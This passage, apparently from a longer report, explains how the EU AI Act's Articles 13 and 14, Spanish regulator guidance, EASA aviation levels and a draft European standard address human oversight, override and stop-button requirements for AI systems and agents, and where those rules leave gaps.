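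If attention falls, employers can schedule breaks, rotate people between jobs and have them regularly do the work without the agent. Mitchell and colleagues base this advice on research into other kinds of automation, so how well it works for agents is still unknown.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires explanations and overrides only for AI systems in its high-risk category. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI has postponed these requirements from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the new dates, and the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives examples of the systems they cover.

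| High-risk systems | Duties begin |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into products that EU product-safety law already covers | 2 August 2028 |

In the European Commission's text, *Article 13* of the Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The supplier must also provide clear instructions that cover the system's purpose, expected accuracy, known risks, oversight measures and planned changes. Where relevant, the instructions must also explain how to collect and interpret the system's logs.

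Article 14 deals with control. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people whom an organisation assigns to this job must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for unexpected behaviour
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
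- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The Act sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The organisation may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have verified it separately. The Act allows exceptions in policing, border control, migration and asylum if the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law.

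These articles cover most of the controls that people lacked in the earlier cases, but they leave out much of the detail. Article 14 doesn't set a maximum time for stopping a system or a test for the stop button. A button could reliably stop a system after 13 seconds when the system can do irreversible harm in nine. A regulator could object to such a button because the article requires "effective" oversight, but the supplier has no time limit to design for.

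Article 14 also requires that people be able to stay aware of automation bias, but it does not specify how attentive they must be. A supplier might try to comply by putting a warning on the screen, although warnings did not keep the Tesla driver's hands on the wheel. Article 14 does not require that people have time to review the basis of a recommendation, which is part of the FDA's test for hospital software. It does require that people be able to reverse an output, but this is of little use if someone has already acted on it.

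The two articles concern the organisation that uses a system and the people assigned to oversee that system. They don't give a stop button or an explanation to everyone the system affects. If a hospital assigned oversight only to physicians, a nurse who disagreed with an alert might still have to find a physician.

For office agents, the largest gap in the rules is their scope. An assistant that only moves meetings or tidies files probably isn't high-risk, so neither article would apply to it. They could apply if an employer used the same assistant to help decide whom to hire, since employment is one of the high-risk fields.

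Spain's AI supervisory agency has published a practical guide to Article 14 for companies (AESIA, 2025). It gives the example of a smart insulin pump that recommends the wrong dose because its sensor has failed. If no doctor checks the dose, the patient may inject it. The guide recommends more checks and stronger governance where less human oversight is possible. That would suit an agent that works at night, when nobody is there to stop it. The guide is not legally binding, and its December 2025 revision came before the new dates took effect.

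### Aviation guidance and technical standards

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems by their relationship with the person using them. At Level 1, AI assists a person. At Level 2, which EASA calls human-AI teaming, it makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight. At Level 3, it works with little or no human intervention in real time. On this scale, the file agent would be at Level 2 while the organiser watched it and at Level 3 if it worked overnight.

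EASA published guidance on the first two levels in March 2024. A proposed new version adds Level 3, where the person may be somewhere else or not present at all. At that level, a stop button in the cockpit would not help, so safety would have to depend more on limits set beforehand and on the system responding safely when nobody answers.

EASA separately proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The trade publication Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal covers human factors for Levels 1 and 2, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. The second proposal matters because people have very different amounts of time to intervene. A maintenance planner may have hours to reject a recommendation, while a pilot may have only seconds to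 respond to a fault.

European standards bodies are also working on prEN 18229-1, a technical standard for logging, transparency and human oversight, which AESIA listed as still in development in December 2025. The standard could make the AI Act's requirement for a stop button much more precise. For example, it could require suppliers to state how quickly each dangerous action becomes irreversible, then show in tests with ordinary users that nearly all of them can stop the action before that point.
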